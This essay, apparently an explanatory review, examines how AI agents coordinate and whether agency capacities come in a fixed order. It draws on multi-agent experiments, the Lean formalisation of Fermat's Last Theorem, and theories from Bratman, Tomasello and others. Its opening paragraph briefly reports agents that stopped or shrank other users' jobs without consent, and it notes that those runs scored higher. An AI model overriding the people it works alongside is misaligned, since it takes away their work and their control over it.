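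In the lab, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, and the runs in which they did so usually had higher total scores. An outcome can therefore be better for the group even when some agents ignore their partners.

In the clinic, messages again achieved little. Opus 5 teams failed to book some patients with scattered facts in time, and in 80% of these cases some agent had all the facts by the end. Teams did better when their agents could not send direct messages, though they could still read shared patient notes. Three instructions, including one not to send urgent patients elsewhere, raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. Part of this gain may come from the instructions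 telling the teams the clinic's priorities, rather than from better coordination.

In the last setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a particular request. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but it was in that agent's context at the right moment only 47% to 67% of the time. When the researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged.

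These agents had no common goal, so their results don't show that they failed to keep a shared intention. Even a common goal may not be enough if the agents think too much alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between two services with a combined capacity of eight jobs. In two models, agents chose each service at nearly the same rate whether everyone in the group received the same number or each received a different one. But groups with different numbers wasted less capacity because their members were less likely to make the same choice.

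### Dozens of agents and one proof

In August 2026 a team of dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic, the only mathematical guidance from people was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about what to do next. Google (2026) announced that teams of agents using Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science.

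In the first attempts at the Fermat project, the agents lost track of the state of the work and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated each other's work. The agents succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements and the links between them. An agent could consult the graph to find a theorem that needed proving, and search descriptions of earlier theorems for one it could reuse.

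Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that, besides taking jobs from a list, the agents wrote the statements themselves and usually checked that another agent's statement was true before anyone worked on it. These checks caught several false statements. On the third day, an agent dropped its planned route after another agent pointed out a mistake. On the fourth day, an agent noticed that a result listed as a few days' work depended on a theorem expected to take months.

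### What made the difference?

The Fermat team differed from the CooperBench pairs in its model, task, tools and how its results were checked, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. Comparisons that keep the model and tasks fixed are more useful. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) provides some of these in a small set of experiments on 14 tasks whose features were especially hard to separate.

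| Change | Model and tasks | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging code as well as messages | GPT-5.5, 50 tasks | 13 | 28 |
| Using Relic in place of a plain pair | Claude Opus 4.6, 47 tasks | 13 | 28 |
| Working in turn, each agent building on the last one's code | GPT-5.5, 14 tasks | 2 | 5 |
| Working in turn and leaving a test that the next agent must pass | GPT-5.5, the same 14 tasks | 5 | 8 |

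Better models alone are therefore a poor explanation, since the same model can double its score under a different arrangement. When agents were linked only by messages, GPT-5.5 also did not narrow the relative gap that Khatua and colleagues had found in GPT-5. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra agents and the older GPT-5.4 agents coordinated through a shared store in 50 of 50 trials each, without being told to. The small GPT-5-nano did so in 45 of 49, and one of Google's Pro models never did. A strong model may still have been necessary for the Fermat proof, because each agent has to be able to prove its own share of the theorems. Running a weaker model on the same platform would help to test this.

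Central direction isn't enough either. The sepsis teams had a manager from the start and still did worse than a single agent. In the software-release setting, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead as with one, as long as every agent knew the order of priority. A lead helped in the research lab, where nobody had ranked the jobs, and in CooperBench, where someone had to merge the code. Direction seems to work by supplying something specific that the team lacks, which the agents can sometimes get another way.

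The failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem were also written in Lean, and some of their lines ended up in the final proof, so machine-checked results can't be the whole explanation. In the CooperAgents experiments, tests helped only when a second agent had broken the first agent's feature, which was the fault they targeted. On another 14 tasks where that hadn't happened, adding tests changed the score from 9 to 8.

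How well agents coordinate depends partly on how cleanly the work divides. On the tasks that were hardest to separate, GPT-5.5 agents did worse when they worked in parallel than when they took turns. CooperBench also had a planner try to divide those tasks differently, into independent parts, but the planner couldn't determine which lines each part would touch until an agent had written the code. A mathematical proof is much easier to divide. Once agents agree on the statement of a theorem, they can build on it without reading its proof, or even before the proof exists.

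Lean checks the proof against that same formal statement, so the Fermat project can't separate the effect of dividing the work cleanly from the effect of machine checking. Its early failures suggest that the two together aren't enough without an up-to-date shared record, although Anthropic changed several things at once when it adopted Prove2Me. A controlled test would give the same agents the same theorems, with and without the graph, and repeat the comparison on software that divides equally well.

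### The agents or the arrangement?

The Fermat team coordinated partly because of Prove2Me, just as a single agent's performance depends partly on the harness that checks its work. The same agents might do much worse with only a message channel.

An experiment by Du and colleagues helps separate the effect of giving agents rules from the effect of enforcing them. They gave software projects to new agents with no memory of earlier work. The agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of cases without inherited rules, 34.6% with an earlier team's rules as ordinary text, and 41.2% when the software also enforced those rules. More than half of the improvement therefore came from rules that the agents had to read and apply for themselves, and the rest came from enforcement.

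Agents can also help build the arrangement. Across 60 runs, Relic's agents proposed 497 rules, 280 of which came into sustained use. But Du and colleagues designed the process for proposing and adopting rules, just as people built the platform for the Fermat team.

None of this settles whether the Fermat agents shared an intention in Bratman's sense. An agent could pick the next open theorem from the graph without caring whether any other agent succeeded, much as strangers on a crowded sidewalk avoid one another. Pointing out another agent's mistake looks more like support for a partner, but the reviewer may just have been doing its assigned job. A tester could stop assigning reviews and let an agent come across a false statement that another agent was about to spend a day on. If the first agent reliably interrupted its own proof to warn the other, that would be better evidence of a shared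 aim than the finished theorem is.

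## Do the capacities come in a fixed order?

An agent can have some of the capacities of a reflective planner without others. It can notice its mistakes without correcting them, and coding agents that do well alone often fail in pairs. Many philosophers and psychologists still arrange such capacities in a hierarchy, with simple goal pursuit at the bottom and reflection or cooperation near the top.

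A fixed order could mean that one capacity can't exist without another, that one arises before another as a species evolves or a child grows up, or that an engineer should build or repair one before another. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others. Most babies crawl before they walk, but some learn to walk without ever crawling, so the usual order doesn't show that walking depends on crawling. Dependence also doesn't determine the order of building, since a roof needs walls to hold it up but a factory can make the roof first.

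The same goes for the agent moving a firm's database. If its engineers gave it a plan file in March and a checking routine in June, that order wouldn't show that checking needs a plan file. Even if checking did need one, the engineers might do better to repair the checks first, because faulty checks were letting most of the damaged records through.

### Ladders made of imaginary creatures

In the 1970s the philosopher Paul Grice proposed a method he called creature construction. He imagined designing a series of creatures, each with the abilities of the one before and something extra to help it cope better. The point is to see what each new ability adds.

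Bratman uses this method to study human agency. He starts with a creature that acts on whatever it wants at the moment, given its beliefs. Later creatures can reflect on their desires, make plans, and keep to a plan when their preferences temporarily shift. Eventually he reaches creatures with self-governing policies about how much a desire should count. He also thinks the capacity to plan supports both action over time and shared action.

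Bratman mainly claims that planning, with some additions, is enough for the other capacities. That would still hold if some creatures governed themselves or acted together in another way, which he allows is possible. The creatures in his series are fictional, so it isn't a history of how human agency evolved. An engineer who has already built a planner can treat the series as one possible way to add the other capacities.

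A fixed order can also follow from how the capacities are defined. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) describe three levels of agency that might make an AI system matter morally. An intentional agent pursues goals through beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also endorse or reject those states. A rational agent can do both, and can assess whether its attitudes and actions are justified and adopt principles as rules of conduct.

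Every reflective agent is an intentional agent by Long and colleagues' definition, but that definition leaves open whether the skill of reflecting depends on having intentions. Suppose a language model reads the migrating agent's plan file and points out that two intentions in it conflict. The model has some of the skill that reflection requires, though it may have no lasting intentions of its own.

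Long and colleagues also think that many animals have limited forms of all three levels. An animal therefore doesn't have to perfect one level before it starts to develop the next.

### One theory with two timelines

The developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello has proposed a sequence meant to describe real creatures. In his 2022 book *The Evolution of Agency*, he traces four main types of agency on the line that led to humans: goal-directed, intentional, rational and socially normative. In *An agency-based model of executive and metacognitive regulation* (2024), he also calls the third type metacognitive, divides the fourth into joint and collective agency, and sets out when each appears in children.

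| Type of agency | What the agent can do | First appeared in | Appears in children at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Decide whether to take an opportunity | Early vertebrates | Early infancy |
| Intentional | Imagine several options and choose one | Early mammals | 9–12 months |
| Metacognitive | Reassess its decisions and regulate its own thinking | Early great apes | 3–4 years |
| Joint | Pursue a goal with a partner | Early humans | 9–12 months |
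| Collective | Follow and enforce a group's norms | *Homo sapiens* | 3–4 years |

Tomasello's evidence for the first change in children includes a well-known mistake. An eight-month-old who sees a toy disappear under a cloth will pull the cloth away. But if she has just found the toy under one cloth and then sees someone hide it under a second, she often looks under the first again. At around 11 months, children reliably choose the right cloth. Tomasello thinks that younger infants decide only whether to act on an opportunity, while older ones compare two options and suppress the one they reject. He grants that the mistake is partly a failure to stop repeating an action, but he thinks that choosing between options already involves such restraint.

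In Tomasello's theory, joint agency evolved after metacognitive agency but appears two or three years before it in childhood. Taken at face value, this implies that neither depends on the other, at least in its simplest form. One-year-olds can act with a partner before they develop metacognition, and great apes reflect on their decisions although they never evolved joint agency.

The dates are open to dispute. In *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020) criticise an earlier version of the theory, in which children's step from joint to collective agency mirrors an evolutionary step that Tomasello linked to competition between groups. But in one experiment, children raced an opponent to fill a stick with beads, and those under four or five didn't realise they could win by taking beads the opponent needed. Three-year-olds may therefore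 care about rules before they can compete in the way the evolutionary story requires.

Moll and colleagues also show that the age at which a capacity appears can depend heavily on how it is defined. Tomasello holds that children relate to others as "second persons", partners who can make claims on each other, from about age three. Moll and colleagues use a less demanding definition. They point out that babies of two or three months smile and coo at people and get upset when an adult's face goes blank, and they take this as evidence that babies already expect a response.

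Biologists have similar doubts about the other timeline. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* questions Tomasello's choice to begin with reptiles, since many fish and even some invertebrates behave in fairly sophisticated ways. The abilities form a spectrum, so his types are hard to separate strictly.

Planning is especially hard to place at a single point in the order. Tomasello thinks it begins in the second half of the first year, when infants start to imagine the results of their actions. Five-year-olds still struggle to make plans that contain sub-plans or alternatives for different outcomes, and adult planning develops fully only in adolescence. Children therefore begin to plan before they reflect on their thinking, but they are still learning to plan long after they start to reflect.

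Psychologists also disagree about which parts of self-regulation come first. Tomasello puts the control of action well before metacognition. Symeonidou, Doherty and Ross (2025) describe Deanna Kuhn's proposal that the ability to monitor one's own thinking may instead be a foundation for controlling thoughts and behaviour and for understanding other minds. Tomasello and Kuhn may partly be describing different abilities, since stopping yourself from reaching for the wrong cloth is much easier than controlling a train of thought.

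The ladder picture also assumes that earlier capacities stay the same when a creature gains later ones. Moll and colleagues contrast "additive" theories, on which shared intentionality leaves the older capacities as they were, with "transformative" theories, on which it changes all of human thought. They welcome Tomasello's move towards the transformative kind. If a transformative theory is right, a squirrel and an adult human may both choose between options, but the human also draws on later capacities in choosing.

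### Acting together before understanding minds

Bratman's conditions for shared intention seem to require considerable insight into other minds. Each partner has intentions about the other's intentions, and each knows that the other knows this. Children play pretend games together before they begin to grasp, at around four, that someone can have a false belief. Deborah Tollefsen argued in 2005 that young children therefore act jointly without meeting Bratman's conditions. She suggested that joint attention, in which two people attend to something together, could partly replace common knowledge.

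Some psychologists think that acting with others helps children learn how minds work. Stephen Butterfill argued in 2012 that joint action can't explain that learning if children must already understand minds to act jointly.

*Pro-social cognition* suggests how toddlers might help a partner without knowing what the partner believes. Suppose Max takes an umbrella. We could say that he wants to stay dry and believes the umbrella will help. We could also say that he is taking it in order to stay dry, or that getting wet is unpleasant and an umbrella prevents it. Only the first explanation mentions Max's beliefs and desires. A toddler who thinks in one of the other ways could still see what a partner is trying to do and help.

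Bratman replies that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention, not necessary. This answers the counterexample, but it also means his theory can't show that children must understand other minds before they act together. The children's games don't show that joint action can exist without planning, either. The children may lack insight into beliefs and still have simple intentions, and on Tomasello's timeline intentional and joint agency appear in the same few months.

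Philip Pettit goes further in putting social interaction first. In *When Minds Converse* (2025), he imagines creatures that have beliefs and desires but no language, and asks what would happen if they began to talk. They would have a reason to check the evidence before speaking if others were going to rely on what they said. Once they could deliberately make up their minds in order to answer someone else, they could do it for themselves, so judgement and reasoning would grow out of conversation.

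Pettit's account is another imaginary construction, so it has the same limits as Bratman's. It shows how conversation could lead to judgement but doesn't rule out other routes. The two constructions are also compatible. Pettit's creatures act on beliefs and desires before they talk. A creature might make simple plans at that stage but need conversation before it could question its goals.

Several other accounts trace reflection to social life. According to *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, an animal can choose actions by their expected results without representing its own mental states. Our ancestors may have become aware of how they made choices partly by learning to interpret others' minds and applying the same ideas to themselves. Tomasello suggests that children become flexible thinkers in a similar way. They first have to coordinate their view of something with a partner's,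 and can later consider several views alone.

*The SocialAI school* presents a framework for artificial agents based partly on Tomasello's theory, in which early social abilities help children develop other kinds of thinking. That doesn't mean a machine must develop social abilities first. A language model learns from vast amounts of human conversation before it interacts with a partner, so it can acquire reasoning that people may first have developed together.

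### When one failure hides another

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, built a ladder from the mistakes of language models. They gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts, sorted the failures, and arranged the abilities involved in five levels:

1. **Tool use.** One model was looking for customers in the gold loyalty tier and entered "gold" as a customer's ID number.
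2. **Planning.** Asked who had bought a recalled product, two models searched the orders straight away, using the product's name in place of the ID they should have looked up first.
3. **Adaptability.** Three models searched for a brand under "Vortex Labs", found nothing because the database had "VortexLabs", and told the customer that the shop didn't stock it.
4. **Groundedness**, or keeping track of the facts at hand. One model knew that the year was 2025 but searched the orders for 2024.
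5. **Common sense.** A customer asked for a refund on a package that had already arrived, and GPT-5 didn't classify the request as a return.

Weaker models mostly failed at the first two levels, and stronger ones at the last two. GPT-5.2, the best model in the study, completed 61% of the tasks. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that development isn't strictly linear, since the abilities overlap and can improve in parallel. They left counting the failures at each level to later work.

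The pattern could arise even if the abilities didn't depend on each other. Ritchie and colleagues point out that weaker models rarely got far enough for common sense to be the main obstacle. Suppose every task requires a model to use a tool and then apply common sense. Two models both get the common-sense step wrong 30% of the time, but one fails at the tool in 80% of tasks and the other in 5%.

| | Weak tool user | Strong tool user |
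|---|---|---|
| Fails at the tool | 80% | 5% |
| Fails at common sense | 6% | 28.5% |
| Succeeds | 14% | 66.5% |
| Would succeed with perfect tool use | 70% | 70% |
| Would succeed with perfect common sense | 20% | 95% |

Both models have the same common sense, but the first model's trouble with tools hides most of its common-sense mistakes. Someone who looked only at the failures would wrongly conclude that the second model, the strong tool user, had reached a level where common sense was the problem.

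The example also shows why the best order in which to fix abilities needn't match the order in which they depend on each other. An engineer should fix tool use first in one model and common sense first in the other, although neither ability needs the other to exist. Ritchie and colleagues recommend their hierarchy for diagnosing a model and deciding what to work on. It can serve that purpose even if not every agent has to acquire the capacities in that order.

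In another of their examples, an ability from one level made up for a weakness at another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented an email address for a customer, which was a failure of groundedness. When the search with that address found nothing, the model tried other details and recovered.

Language-model agents have developed in a different order from animals. According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), prediction in brains is a by-product of controlling behaviour. Developers, by contrast, train a language model to predict text before they connect it to tools and software that let it act. Such a model could explain a principle of good planning before it had ever carried out a plan.

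In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) applies his evolutionary sequence to AI and suggests that researchers who want more human-like systems could learn from it. That advice is reasonable, but an engineer who only needs a database moved reliably may prefer to develop the capacities in a different order.

### Profiles instead of rungs

Another response is to give up the single scale. Chai and Railton's working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) describes an agent by how far it has each of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner both have low levels of these capacities, but their strengths differ. The larva can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place to settle on a reef, but it can't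 plan. The vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room and start work when the floor gets dusty.

Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning, and acting for reasons. One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Suppose the migrating agent plans better than a cat, but the cat starts more of its activity without prompting. Then the two cannot be ranked by overall agency.

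Profiles work well for describing AI systems because their strengths can be very uneven. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) profiles four systems, including a self-driving car and AlphaGo, which could plan very well but only in Go.

But a profile still has some order. Dung thinks the other four dimensions presuppose at least minimal goal-directedness. A robot that moved at random might not need anyone's help, but it would have no goals of its own to pursue independently. He otherwise considers the four conceptually independent, so an agent could in principle score high on any of them and low on the rest.

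Chai and Railton's list is also partly ordered. They define expectation as combining representation with goal-directedness to estimate the value of an action, and learning as revising expectations when things turn out differently. By these definitions, a system without expectations couldn't learn, however it was built.

Conceptual independence is also a weak result for an engineer. It means only that we can describe, without contradiction, an agent that has one capacity and lacks another, such as one that acts for reasons but can't plan. In practice, these two capacities might always fail together because both rely on the same memory. If acting for reasons did depend on planning, researchers who compared many real systems would find none that had the first capacity without the second. They could also find none because nobody had tried to build one.

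### Choosing ends and means together

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference paper, challenges Bratman's order more directly. It interprets Bratman as claiming that an agent ends deliberation by forming an intention, and only then switches from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The paper argues that reinforcement learning, in which agents learn the value of actions from their results, doesn't support this division.

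The argument relies on a version in which an agent learns a model of its surroundings, including how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. The agent plans by simulating a series of actions with the model and working out their expected results. Each simulation includes both an outcome and the actions that lead to it, so the agent chooses the end and the means in one process.

Suppose the migrating agent has to decide which table to move next. Moving the addresses is worth 10 to the firm and moving the phone numbers is worth 8, before subtracting the work involved. The addresses take 2 units of work if a fast tool runs and 6 if it doesn't. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 4. The phone numbers take 1 unit. An agent that picked the more valuable table before looking for a method would choose the addresses, for an expected net value of 6, while one that simulated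 both jobs first would choose the phone numbers, for a net value of 7.

The paper is right that an agent should often consider means before it chooses an end, but Bratman's theory can allow for this. An agent can compare rough ways of moving each table, decide which one to move, and then work out the method in detail. The disagreement is partly about the word "planning", which the paper uses for the simulation that leads to a decision and Bratman uses mainly for forming plans and filling them in.

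An agent usually can't simulate everything before it commits to anything. A job with ten steps and three ways of doing each has 59,049 complete sequences. A program can avoid trying them all, for example by settling the early steps and leaving the later ones open. An agent that settled each step before turning to the next would consider only 30 options, though it might miss the best combination.

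A bigger problem is that choosing ends and means together doesn't determine how long the choice should last. If the agent simulates both jobs again an hour later and its estimate for the addresses has risen from 6 to 7.1, it will leave the phone numbers half copied, just as it might if it broke a tie again each time.

Someone who favours reinforcement learning could reply that the agent's model should include the harm done by switching, such as a half-copied table or a partner's wasted work. The agent would then usually carry on without a separate rule about intentions, which would reproduce much of the stability that Bratman wants. But the agent would need a good model of everyone who relies on its choice, and it would have to use computing time to reach the same answer every hour. If it stores the answer instead, it has an intention in the functional sense.

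Reinforcement learning already has something like commitment. In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described "options", courses of action that each have a rule for when to start, a way of acting and a rule for when to stop. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* mentions options as a way to group fine movements, such as those in picking up a drink. An agent that follows an option until its stopping rule applies is committed to it for that time. Sutton and colleagues also proved that an agent that knows the true values of its options does at least as well by dropping one whenever another is worth more. Their result doesn't account for the time and effort that thinking takes or for the needs of partners, which are Bratman's two reasons for settling things early.

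Experiments could test whether people who look ahead also commit to their choices, which the paper leaves open. It cites studies in which a person's first choice affects which options come next. People's first choices reflect what they are likely to find at the second stage, so they seem to look ahead. A researcher could let them make the first choice, slightly improve the option they rejected, and allow them to switch without penalty. People who only compared simulated values would switch after any improvement they noticed, while people who had formed an intention would ignore small improvements.

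### Taking a capacity away

A single clear case of one capacity without another is enough to refute the claim that the first requires the second. For example, young children may be able to act jointly with others without understanding that beliefs can be false. It is much harder to show that one capacity does depend on another. If every child acquires two abilities in the same order, the second may depend on the first, or it may take longer to mature.

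Researchers can remove parts of an artificial agent to see which abilities depend on them, but they can't do this with a toddler. To test whether the migrating agent needs settled intentions to work with its partner, they could run copies of the pair with and without the record of what each agent has decided. If the pairs finished, say, 80% of their joint tasks with the record and 35% without it, coordination would seem to depend on the record.

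The researchers would still need to rule out other explanations. Losing any large set of notes might confuse the agents, so the researchers should remove an equal amount of unrelated text from some copies. If pairs of these copies also drop to about 35%, the result would be weak evidence about intentions. If they stay near 80%, the record mattered in a way the unrelated text did not. The agents might also have lost their individual skills, so the researchers should check whether each can still do its own job alone.

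The researchers should then test the reverse. They could remove everything an agent knows about its partner and see whether it still keeps to its own plans. If it does, the dependence probably runs only one way. If removing either capacity makes the other fail, both may depend on something else, such as memory.

Next, the researchers could let the partner remind the migrating agent of its decisions. If success returned to nearly 80%, coordination would need one member of the pair to keep a settled plan, but it wouldn't have to be the migrating agent. They could also test agents of a different design, since a result from one harness only shows how that harness works. If an agent coordinated well without keeping any question settled, that would show that coordination doesn't always depend on doing so.

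Such experiments can't test an order that follows from definitions. If a self-governing policy is a kind of intention, an agent without intentions can't have one. But the researchers could remove the agent's intentions and see whether it still gave safety the same weight under pressure. If it did, that weight would be coming from something other than a policy in Bratman's sense.
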